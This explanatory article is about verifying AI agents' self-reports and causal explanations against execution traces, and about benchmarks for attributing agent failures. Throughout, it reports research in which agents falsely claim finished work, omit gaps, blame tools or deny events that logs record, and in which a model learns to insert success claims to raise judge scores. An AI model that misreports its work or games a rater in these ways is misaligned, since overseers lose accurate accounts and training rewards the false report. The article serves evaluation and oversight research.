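# Checking AI agents' explanations of success and failure against execution traces

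## What an agent's causal explanation claims, and what it can be checked against

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions such as querying a database, running a command, sending an email or paying a refund. It works through a task in many steps, and when it stops, it usually writes a message to the person who set the task, listing what it did and often explaining why the work went well or badly. People act on those explanations. A developer who reads that a payment failed because a server was down will check the server. A person or a model may also read the message when scoring the run, and the score may be used to train the agent further. Researchers disagree about how to find out whether the explanations are true.

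### How an agent runs, and who writes what

The model only produces text, and ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, connects it to everything else. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes scaffolding as code that structures the agent's inputs and outputs and mediates its interactions with users and tools. At each step, the scaffold gives the model its standing instructions, the user's request and a record of what has happened so far. The model may write some reasoning before it writes a request to use a tool, including details such as an order number or an amount. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished or reaches the step limit.

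Every tool call passes through the scaffold, so the scaffold can log which tool was called, with what inputs, what it returned, and when. This record of actions and tool outputs is the execution trace. The trajectory is the trace plus the text the agent wrote along the way, including any visible reasoning. Usage in the field is looser. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" for the same complete record. This is inconvenient for checking explanations, because that record mixes entries logged by software with text written by the agent whose explanation is in doubt.

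An execution trace is only partly independent of the agent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions of developers working with coding agents. They treat the agent's plan and final report as narration, but not the log, because the scaffold records the log and the agent does not compose it. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, point out that a record without the narration still consists of tool calls that the agent chose. If an agent never opened the current refund policy, for example, its trace contains nothing about that policy.

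An agent's visible reasoning is part of its claim rather than evidence to check the claim against. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) calls such reasoning necessary but insufficient, because it makes a long run readable but is the agent's report about itself and can differ from what drove the behaviour.

The self-report is the agent's account of its own work, usually given in the final message, and the causal self-report is the part that explains why the task succeeded or failed. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, a report mentioned only about one action in eleven. Their method sorts the claims in a report into what the agent did, what it did not do and what it achieved, with no separate type for claims about why.

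Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, treat unsupported causal explanations as a class of unfaithful claim. Of the 339 claims they collected that a developer had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 25 (7.4%) were in this class. In one case, an application played no sound, and the agent blamed a single component of the audio chain. An earlier assessment had only raised this as a possibility, and no observation isolated that component. The 7.4% share is probably a poor estimate of how often agents get causes wrong, because developers notice a broken feature much more easily than a mistaken diagnosis. In a separate sample of 435 reports, which did not depend on anyone objecting, 37.24% contained at least one unfaithful claim of any kind.

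### From score to reward

An agent's statement about the outcome is separate from the outcome itself. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that it booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. A checker is a program that uses the final state, such as the contents of that database, to decide whether the agent did the task. Many tasks have no checker or only a partial one, so a rater scores the run. The rater is either a person or a language model, called a model judge.

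Developers use these scores to compare agents and as reward in reinforcement learning, where a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of high-scoring runs more probable and the text of low-scoring runs less probable. That text includes the agent's final message. If a rater is slightly more lenient when the message blames a tool, training reinforces the blaming along with any good work in the run, even if nobody intends it.

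Ezell and colleagues list feedback among the possible causes of incidents for a similar reason, which is that users may reward agreeable answers over correct ones. Yang and colleagues argue that an evaluator that credits a stated accomplishment without examining the records rewards the report rather than the work. Their best example is Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what tools would return. During training, it learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised the judge's scores without changing its accuracy. Because the model was simulating an environment rather than explaining its own failures, the case shows only that a model can learn to claim success when a judge rewards such claims.

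### A refund that came out wrong

In an invented case, an agent handles a customer's refund. At step 4 it opens an outdated version of the refund policy. At step 9 its order lookup times out, but it tries again at step 10 and the lookup works. At step 14 it pays the customer the wrong amount. In its final message, the agent says the refund was wrong because the order system timed out.

Both mishaps are common in agent testing. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) is a set of 100 synthetic tasks about what agents report after something has gone wrong, and its five families of failure include unavailable retrieval and stale data. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office where an agent must work out compensation for a late delivery. The office contains both the current policy and an outdated one, and a checker compares the refund with the correct amount to the cent.

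The agent's message describes only events that happened, including the timeout at step 9, but whether the timeout caused the error is unknown. The log also shows that the retry worked and that a stale policy had been in the agent's context since step 4, which makes the policy a plausible cause. The timeout may still have mattered, because the agent might have looked for a newer policy at step 10 if it had not been busy with the retry.

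### Three claims in one "because"

A statement of the form "it failed because of X" bundles three claims. X happened. X came before the failure and was connected to it. And the outcome would have differed without X. The same goes for "it succeeded because of X". Suppose that in another run the agent pays the right amount and credits its own search for a newer policy:

| What the explanation claims | "It failed because the order system timed out" | "It succeeded because I searched for a newer policy" | What can test it |
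|---|---|---|---|
| X happened | The lookup timed out | The agent ran the search | The execution trace |
| X came first and was connected to the outcome | The timeout changed something that led to the wrong payment | The search turned up the policy that set the amount | The execution trace, for the order of events and for values passing between steps; for the rest, only the agent's own text |
| The outcome would have differed without X | Had the lookup worked at once, the amount would have been right | Without the search, the amount would have been wrong | Reruns with X changed, compared with reruns where nothing changes |

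Checking whether X happened is the easy part, but some explanations cite something the agent didn't do ("because I never checked the date"). The reader then has to confirm that the log has no entry for it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do this, counting "I did not modify the file" as supported when no log entry touches that file.

Connections between steps are harder to check. The log gives the order of events, and it often lets a reader follow a value from one step to the next. If the amount paid at step 14 matches the rate in the policy from step 4, those two steps are connected. The timeout returned no value, so it cannot have supplied a wrong number. It could only have affected the outcome by changing what the model chose to do next, and the scaffold does not log how the model makes that choice.

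Ezell and colleagues' table matching kinds of records to kinds of causes suggests that explanations excusing the agent are often easier to document than those that fault it. Tool errors and outputs can be used to test causes in the agent's surroundings, such as an unreachable service. For the agent's own lapses, such as overlooking a date, the activity log offers mainly what the agent did and what it wrote while reasoning. An oversight usually leaves no record, unlike a timeout, which produces an error message.

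No record of a single run can settle whether the outcome would have differed without X, because the run happened once, with X in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the modern version of this counterfactual view of causation to David Lewis, who held that one event depends on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. Two details of his theory apply to agents almost unchanged.

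- To judge what would have happened without X, Lewis holds the past fixed until just before X. Counterfactual replay does the same in software: an evaluator restores the run to that point, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. In the refund case the outdated policy stays in the agent's context, and only the timeout goes.
- For processes that involve chance, Lewis asks whether the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. Agents vary from run to run, so a single rerun that comes out right proves little. The evaluator also needs placebo replays, which restore and continue the run with nothing changed and so measure how often the outcome changes by luck.

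A step can be connected to an outcome without making a difference to it, so connection and difference need separate tests. Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that "cause" covers two relations: production, where one event helps bring about another, and dependence, where the second would not have occurred without the first. In the standard example, one assassin shoots and another holds fire because the first shoots. The shot kills the victim, who would have died anyway without it. Similarly, suppose the shop's files hold a second copy of the outdated policy, and the agent would have opened that copy had it missed the one at step 4. Then step 4 produced the wrong amount, but changing step 4 alone would not correct it. A rerun that changes X and gets the same outcome therefore does not prove that X played no part.

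Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* defines an actual cause using equations that model what would happen if something changed. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (2022) gives a later version of the definition with three conditions. First, the cause and the effect both occurred. Second, changing the cause removes the effect, with an exception for cases where a backup cause would then produce it. Third, the cause includes nothing superfluous, so "the timeout and the customer's spelling" fails if the timeout alone meets the first two conditions.

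Explanations of success raise two further problems. First, the success may not be real. In Yang and colleagues' collection, 69.3% of the disputed claims overstated what the work had achieved, so a checker or an inspection of the result has to confirm the success before anyone considers its causes. Second, success usually depends on many things going right. The agent could not have issued the correct refund without logging in first, but nobody would credit the login. An agent that credits its own clever step may therefore pass the test of difference and still overstate how much that step contributed.

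Where an explanation places credit or blame depends partly on its wording. "The order system timed out" and "I relied on an old policy" can both be true of the same run, but the first blames a tool and the second blames the agent. Attribution framing is wording that assigns credit or blame to the agent, a tool, the user or circumstances. If it sways the rater, it can be misleading even when every event it describes happened.

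### Four positions

Four answers are on offer to the question of what to do with an agent's "because".

- Trust the trace: a careful reader of the execution trace can find where a run went wrong, with no need for the agent's opinion or for a rerun.
- Trust only a rerun: nobody has shown that X caused the outcome until someone has changed X in a restored run and seen the outcome change.
- Keep the agent's account and improve it: the agent may have information about its own behaviour that outsiders lack, so the sensible course is to make its explanations more accurate.
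- Hide the account from raters: an agent cannot earn reward by shifting blame or claiming credit if whoever scores the run never sees its words.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because diagnosis and reward are different tasks. A team could withhold the refund agent's message from its raters and still read it when looking for the bug. But some real disagreements remain.

Sources disagree on whether reading a trace can separate a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, say it cannot. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) takes a milder position. It says that the same trace may support several causal explanations and that blaming the last visible error confuses detection with cause, but it still recommends naming the earliest failure that the trace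 can support. Chaduvula and colleagues found that trace-based checks identify which rule of good conduct an agent broke in a given run, and that losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times more prevalent in failed runs. That figure compares groups of runs, so it does not show whether losing track caused any particular run to fail.

Causal claims based on rerunning an agent also need validation. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) aims to identify "which step caused the failure" by intervention rather than correlation, but it validates its method on synthetic cases with known causes. In a real system, the restored run has to behave like the original, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp want the rate of agreement between the two measured before anyone draws a conclusion.

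It is still unclear whether agents have any special knowledge of themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations are more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict behaviour and found that each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Both results are about predicting what a model will do, which is different from knowing why a particular refund went wrong.

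The last disagreement is over what a rater loses by not seeing the agent's account. Setia and colleagues, who look for harm done by agents, use software to withhold the trajectory and final message from one of their judges, instead of telling the judge to ignore them. That judge can only inspect the environment the agent left behind, so it misses harms that leave no evidence there.

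## Checking the facts in an agent's explanation against the log

If an agent blames a timeout and the log contains no timeout, a reader can tell that the explanation is wrong without rerunning the task. This is the main reason to check an explanation claim by claim. Any causal claim that relies on a false fact fails, and the scaffold has usually already recorded the evidence needed to check the facts.

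In one case that Yang and colleagues collected, an agent was investigating why a tool called Fractor had not printed its closing message. The agent reported that Fractor doesn't print the message in dry-run mode. The user then provided output from a dry run that included the message, which disproved the explanation but left the missing message unexplained.

Checking against records also works where a rerun is impossible. Yang and colleagues could not restore the developers' original environments from the transcripts, but they could still check most of the disputed claims against them. Checking records is also cheap. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested Sauron, a system that decides whether an agent met each requirement of a task by looking up evidence in the trace and the final state. Sauron judged 2,586 requirements from 100 personal-assistant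 runs for about $298, or 12 cents per requirement. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unmet requirements it caught with the share of the requirements it flagged that were actually unmet, was 0.96 out of 1. A system that read only the agent's final response scored 0.65.

### Turning a report into verdicts

The first step is to split the report into statements that can be true or false on their own. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model with a fixed prompt to extract 20,641 such claims from the reports. About 63% concerned actions, 32% outcomes and 5% things the agent had not done.

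The next step is to match the claims to log entries. If a claim names a file or a command, a simple program can look for the first entry whose target contains that name. Rules like this settled 45.2% of the claims, and a second use of a language model, called the adjudicator, settled nearly all the rest.

A log entry with a matching name is weak evidence if it concerns the wrong version of the code. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result in the records was for an older version. In a similar example from *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run.

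The absence of a log entry supports a claim that an event did not happen only if the log would have recorded that event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) therefore asks that a claim specify its scope, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. It also proposes testing the log's coverage against a record the agent does not write.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows why coverage matters. When a program imports a library module, Python may search the working folder first, so a planted file with the same name can run instead. The researchers planted such a file in the workspace of agents doing a routine data task. Each time the file ran, it wrote a marker to disk, then passed control to the real module so the task continued normally. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change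 to the files.

The planted code ran in 62 of 90 trials across 15 models, and in 49 of those 62 the final report did not mention the security problem. Of the 13 reports that did, three denied that the code had run, although the monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions in those trials. The denials may have been honest mistakes, because a library can import the planted file without the agent ever naming it. For the same reason, a program that searches the agent's commands for the file's name might find nothing and mark the denial as correct. Inspecting the workspace afterwards would also have been unreliable, since agents had deleted or overwritten the marker in 10 of the 62 trials.

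The last step is to mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not checkable. Sauron has only two verdicts and counts a requirement as unmet if it runs out of budget before finding evidence. That is a sensible default for awarding credit, but it would be unfair for judging honesty, because an agent may truthfully report something that left no record. Yang and colleagues set aside 56 of 395 disputed claims because the records did not establish the state of the work.

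Sometimes one sentence needs two verdicts. In one of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's examples, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but the log contained only text searches over the test files and no command that ran them. The log contradicts the implication that the agent saw the tests pass, but whether they would have passed is not checkable.

Tools can do some of the searching. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) builds a graph from the session's records so that a reviewer can trace a final claim back to the actions, files and checks behind it. The reviewer still has to look at the evidence.

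### How reports differ from logs in 5,851 sessions

In a September 2026 study, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared three records of each session: the plan the agent stated, the log of its tool calls and its final report. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls. To make the records comparable, they reduced each one to a sequence of actions, classified into six types such as reading, writing and executing.

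Their first measure, omission, is the share of log entries that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (log entries matched by a claim ÷ all log entries)

The mean was 0.906, which gives the figure of about one action in eleven. That figure is less damning than it sounds, because it mostly measures how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, the median report had four claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one action. A report with four claims about 59 actions can therefore match at most four of them, or 7%, even if one of the claims is "I updated all the handlers" and truthfully covers ten edits.

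A second test did not depend on matching claims to single actions. A model that saw only the report tried to list the types of action in the log, and its lists scored an F1 of 0.202. Reports therefore do contain little information about the process, but omission is a weak sign of problems in any particular session, because it was only about 1.6 percentage points higher where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

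The finding about plans is more useful for judging explanations. Two more formulas are needed, both built on the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of action types that occurs in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan

drift = LCS(report, plan) ÷ length of report − LCS(report, log) ÷ length of report

The study calls the second quantity "repair". Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits. Two of its three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is one third. If it then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests, the whole report fits the plan but only half of it fits the log, so drift is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Any value above zero means that the report fits the plan better than the log.

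Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, median drift was exactly zero, and drift was positive in 38.7% of them. Drift rose as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.548). When agents followed their plans exactly, median drift was below zero, so the typical report was closer to the log than to the plan. When they departed furthest, their reports resembled the plan more than the work they had done. The relationship held after correcting for the lengths of the three records.

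Drift is a crude measure when a report has only four claims, and it compares the order and type of actions without testing whether any statement is true. It can still help a reviewer decide where to look first. If a run departed from its plan and the agent credits a planned step for its success, the reviewer should check that the step is in the log.

### Language models are lenient when they check claims

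Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested their adjudicator, and it failed. They took 99 claims that the matching rules could not place, hid the model's verdicts and judged by hand whether any action in the log supported each claim. The model had judged 67% of the claims to be supported, compared with 36% for the human coder. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

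The model adjudicator's errors were mostly lenient. It passed 37 claims that the coder rejected and rejected only seven that the coder passed. The sample was chosen to cover all of the adjudicator's verdicts, so the 36% figure does not estimate how often agents tell the truth. The adjudicator found 35.3% of all claims unsupported, and the researchers concluded from this only that the real share is probably higher. Leniency does not weaken the omission results in the same way, because it can only make reports look more complete.

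This is a serious problem for claim checking, because people most want a model's help with the claims that simple rules cannot place. Other designs have done better. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a set of reports along with the records of the work. When they simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it caught 59.71% of them, and 78.75% of its alarms were right. Their own detector, FaithDetector, uses the same model but has it list the claims, compare each with the records and look for known kinds of error. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of its alarms were right.

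Both versions could read the records, so access alone does not explain the gap. The comparison does not show which part of the procedure helped, and the researchers warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The file had been absent before the command, and the command normally creates it.

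Sauron's investigating model must cite the location of its evidence, and a claim fails if the source cannot be found. Ordinary code compares exact values, and a separate model, given only the claim and the cited passage, judges anything that needs interpretation. Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs. Each pair had one run with a planted fault and one without. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's adjudicator instead received a list of candidate actions and judged whether any of them fitted, which may have made it easier to find a match. That may explain the difference in results, but the studies also used different material.

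### How often agents report work they did not do

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents claim to have finished a task when they haven't. Twelve models were given five file-review tasks, such as auditing a billing service for security problems, in 1,140 runs overall. All the files fit in each model's context window. A program worked out from the tool outputs which files the agent had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

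Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and their reports were misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. They falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and did not disclose the gap in another 27.5%. Every model gave misleading reports in at least 59% of its incomplete runs. Requiring agents to share the work with subagents (further agents that each take part of a task) improved coverage, but 83–100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

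Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers deliberately made the tasks large and tedious because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates should not be applied to agent work in general.

The log check could be strict here because the task defined what counted as complete. Status reports are harder to check. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, asked models to label the stage a task had reached, and determined the correct label from the state of the environment before looking at the model's answer. In one experiment, the model had completed one step of a task and another remained. The researchers then withdrew the tool for the remaining step and added a note that another system would handle it. The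 step was still undone, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployed models.

"Completed" may have meant that this assistant had nothing left to do, which was true, so the rise may be less dramatic than it looks. A follow-up experiment varied the two changes separately, and each raised the rate of false completion reports. A reviewer therefore has to establish what was supposed to be done, and by whom, before comparing "done" with a log. Asking the model again is not a substitute for this check. When Wang and colleagues did so in another test, with models that had wrongly reported completion, all 820 answers repeated the error.

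Agents can understate their progress as well as overstate it, so admissions of failure may need as much checking as claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, all nine reports that the records contradicted had claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. But in a customer-service test by Wang and colleagues, most of the wrong labels that models gave midway through a task named a stage the models had already passed.

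### When every fact is true and the cause is missing

The refund was wrong and the order system did time out, so both facts in the refund agent's explanation pass this kind of check. The remaining claim, that the timeout caused the wrong refund, is rated "not checkable".

A tally of two claims supported and none contradicted would make the explanation look correct, even if the real cause was the outdated policy. A lenient adjudicator could also make this worse by finding the timeout in the log and marking the whole sentence as supported, including its causal claim. The causal claim needs its own verdict, and "not checkable" must not count as a pass.

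Even a cautious reviewer would have trouble catching what the agent left out. The message does not mention that the lookup worked on the second try or that the agent had read an old policy. Claim checking starts from the sentences in the report, and none of them is about the policy. The file-review experiment had the same problem on a larger scale, because about a third of its misleading reports contained no false claim of a complete review. Smyth and colleagues could still catch those because they had a list of the files the agent was supposed to open, but nobody has such a list of the causes an explanation should mention.

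Requiring agents to mention every error would not help in the refund case. The agent mentioned the timeout, which was an error, but opening the old policy succeeded, so that step looks like any other successful step in the log. Leaving a step out isn't suspicious in itself either, because ordinary reports omit most of what the agent did. To notice the old policy, someone has to search the whole trace for what could have produced the wrong amount, instead of starting from the agent's explanation.

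Omission also limits how far developers can use claim checking as a training signal. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims encourages agents to leave things out. An agent that wrote only "The refund was wrong" would pass every check. They propose comparing an overstated, an accurate and an overly hedged report on the same work. All three should get the same credit for the task, but the accurate one should get the best score for reporting. For the refund, an agent reporting accurately might write that the lookup timed out once and then worked, that the amount came from the policy opened at step 4, and that it had not established which of these caused the error.

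## Finding the cause by reading the whole trace

A person or model that took no part in the work can read the full trace and find a cause that the agent's message leaves out, such as the outdated refund policy. This reader identifies the step where the run went wrong, and only then compares that answer with the agent's explanation. If the reader picks step 4 and the agent's explanation points to the timeout at step 9, a developer has two specific steps to check.

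Reading the whole trace works on any stored run, including the developer sessions whose environments Yang and colleagues could not restore. It also suits the way agents fail. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent may go wrong without raising an exception, and that an early bad decision may have no visible consequences until many steps later.

Reading the whole trace is also cheap enough to do for every failed run. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) estimates that its system diagnosed 1,228 failed runs for about $1.90 in total. Such diagnoses can help even if many of them are wrong. In *TrajDebug* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an agent's success rate on other tasks rose by 5.7 points on average across three test sets when it was given a model's diagnoses of past failures. Retrying the failed tasks with a diagnosis raised success by 10.8 points, but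 some of those tasks might have passed on a second attempt without one.

### How Who&When set up the problem

Most of this research builds on Who&When, a benchmark introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles take turns working on one task. Annotators labelled each failure with the agent responsible, the decisive step and a written reason.

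The formal definition starts with a run τ, whose outcome Z(τ) is 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone, adjust the later steps so that they are correct too, and call the result τ(i,t). The mistake is decisive if this turns the failure into a success:

Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0

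The decisive step is the earliest step t for which Δ(i,t) = 1. In the refund case, that would be step 4 if opening the old policy counts as a mistake.

The definition covers only mistakes by agents, so a reader who applies it strictly can't blame the timeout, even if the timeout was the cause. The reader must also assume that everything after the correction goes right. Taken literally, this assumption makes almost any early mistake decisive, including one that the agent later repaired. In practice, the annotators had to judge which mistakes were serious enough to have led to the failure.

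Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to read the log:

- All at once: the model gets the task and the complete log, and names the agent and the step in one answer.
- Step by step: the model reads from the beginning and decides at each step whether it contains a mistake. It stops at the first one it finds.
- Binary search: the model says which half of the log contains the mistake, gets only that half, and repeats this until one step is left.

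With GPT-4o as the reader, the all-at-once method was best at naming the agent at fault (53.5%), and the step-by-step method was best at naming the step (14.2%). Random choices would have scored 20.6% and 11.6% on the same averages, so the best results were much better than chance for the agent but only slightly better for the step. Accuracy fell as logs got longer, and on logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero at naming the exact step.

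The results were better in aggregate. For the one hand-built system in the collection, all three methods attributed failures to the same agent most often, and so did the annotators. That could help a developer decide which agent to improve first, even though the reader was usually wrong about the exact step in individual runs.

### Where accuracy stands now

Newer models do much better on the same logs. The table shows how often each reader, without access to the task's correct answer, identified the annotated step. Runs of the hand-built system average about 52 steps, compared with about nine for the automatically generated systems.

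| Reader | Hand-built system (58 runs) | Generated systems (126 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, best of three methods (Zhang and colleagues) | 8.8% | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, asked directly (Qi and colleagues) | 27.6% | 46.8% |
| TrajDebug (Qi and colleagues) | 22.4% | 48.4% |
| BLADE (Guo and colleagues) | 31.0% | 54.0% |

BLADE leads Claude Opus 4.6 by two runs on the hand-built system. Much of the progress since 2025 probably comes from better models. Jev, the model behind BLADE, scored 24.1% and 50.0% when Guo and colleagues used it with the old all-at-once method.

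BLADE adds a check on how each step used the information it received. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart, but a later agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. Tracing the wrong answer back to the program would therefore identify the wrong step. BLADE first estimates which earlier steps each step depends on, then judges whether the later step used its most likely sources faithfully. Finally, it rereads the whole run with those findings, which it can overrule, and chooses the decisive step.

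A failed run usually contains many errors. Qi and colleagues found an average of 7.6 per run in 50 failed runs, and agents had later repaired 62% of the non-decisive ones. Their method, TrajDebug, therefore quotes each wrong statement with the evidence it contradicts, checks whether the agent later fixed the error and whether it affected the outcome, and chooses among the errors that still matter.

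Its average accuracy over seven sets of failures was 34.1%, compared with 31.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model asked directly. On coding runs averaging 120 steps, which are closer to what agents do at work than the nine-step runs, it was right 24.4% of the time.

Readers also need a complete record. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, a collection of 380 runs, 220 of them failures, from three systems that researchers can still execute. *ReCast* (2026) reports that TraceElephant records the context the agent received for every action, along with its output and tool interactions. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, cites gains of up to 76% from using these full traces instead of partial ones. In the refund case, for example, a log of the agent's messages alone would not show that the policy was out of date.

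Finding where a run failed is different from identifying what went wrong there. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has a model decide whether a run supports each error type on a fixed list, such as departing from the task's requirements, and then name the agent responsible for each supported error. With GPT-4.1 on Who&When, the F1 score was 0.43 for the agent and 0.13 for the type of error. No model tested scored above 0.074 for the two together. A causal self-report usually gives both a place and a reason, and models reading a trace seem to be much worse at identifying the reason.

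All of these tests concern failed runs. They provide no evidence on whether a reader can tell why a run succeeded.

### The labels are judgements too

Most of these scores measure agreement with human annotators, who can also be wrong. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling Who&When, or about 27 minutes per failure. They marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain, then discussed those until they reached a consensus.

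Qi and colleagues had three annotators label each of 486 further failures. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on customer-service runs (kappa of 0.91) but less on the long coding runs (0.67). Even perfect agreement would not prove the labels right, because the annotators read the runs without repeating them.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) looked for decisive steps that they could confirm from the environment. They used 596 failed runs in which an agent served simulated airline and retail customers, and success depended on the final state of a database. In each run, they searched for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of the failures (11.1%) had one. In the rest, the agent stopped without finishing, while the goal was still achievable.

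Their definition of a decisive step also differs from Who&When's. In the refund case, their decisive step would be the payment at step 14, because until then the agent could still have paid the right amount. Under Who&When's definition, it would be step 4. Two careful readers could therefore agree about everything that happened and still name different steps. One way to avoid this problem is to score a diagnosis by whether a rerun from the named step succeeds, as Canale and Soulis do.

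### High scores without checking the evidence

When a failure had no confirmed decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is normally at the end. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the trace, was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, it did little better than chance.

Those percentages apply to their own collection, and the last step is not always such a good guess elsewhere. Their proposed correction can be used on any benchmark that publishes its labels:

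positional lift = accuracy of the reader − accuracy of the best fixed-position rule

The fixed rules are to always name the first, middle or last step. Half of the runs are used to pick the best rule, and the other half to measure its accuracy. With this correction, the tested methods gained nothing on failures where the agent gave up, although several published systems kept a clear advantage on other sets.

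Another way to avoid doubtful labels is to cause the error on purpose. In Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor to Who&When, researchers add an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step to make the agent go wrong, then let the run continue, so they know where the error is. BLADE's overall step accuracy of 57.6% is an average over five sets of runs, three of which come from this benchmark.

However, inserted errors can be too easy to spot. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, built a simple classifier that scores each step separately by its words, so it can't compare a claim with earlier evidence. It still found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from the two Who&When Pro systems that record the agent's reasoning. GPT-4.1 read complete runs from one of these systems, a text-game agent called ALFAgent, and found the faulty step in only 58.8% of them.

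In the ALFAgent runs, the recorded reasoning also happened to stop at the inserted error. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the labels, and both scored almost 100%. When they added task-related reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training on these labels, lost at most nine. Models trained to read runs seem much more likely to learn this kind of shortcut than general models without that training.

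Guo and colleagues found an even more obvious giveaway in another part of Who&When Pro. In 636 of 811 runs, one field in the log revealed which step the researchers had tampered with. They removed the field before testing BLADE, but in a study that left it in, a reader could get excellent results just by finding it.

Scores on inserted errors are also a weak guide to how well a method finds the errors agents make by themselves. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a word classifier on AFTraj, a benchmark containing both inserted and natural errors, and each was right 50.3% of the time. The classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. Either one could have scored higher overall with a different mix of errors. Results on natural errors are the better guide for checking a deployed agent's explanations.

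### When the reader sees the agent's explanation first

A reader of the trace is a useful check only if it doesn't take its answer from the agent. Arslan tested agents' accusations in a simulated supply chain, where six agents each handled one stage and filed a report. He planted a defect at one of the first five stages, equally often at each. When the defect was a missing record, agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first stage in 95% of episodes, wherever the record had gone missing. This shows how bad agents' own accusations can be, but each agent had only a local view of the process, so a reader with the full trace might not make the same mistake.

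A separate model, the auditor, then tried to work out where the defect had entered. It was right 26.0% of the time when it used the agents' reports and 63.9% when it used the underlying documents. The gap was wider in episodes where no agent had named the true stage, with the auditor right 4.1% of the time from the reports and 60.3% from the documents. A random guess would have been right 20% of the time.

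Much of the lost accuracy came from the line giving a suspected origin in each report that raised an alarm. When Arslan deleted only that line, accuracy in these episodes rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. Deleting it also helped stronger auditors, raising GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%.

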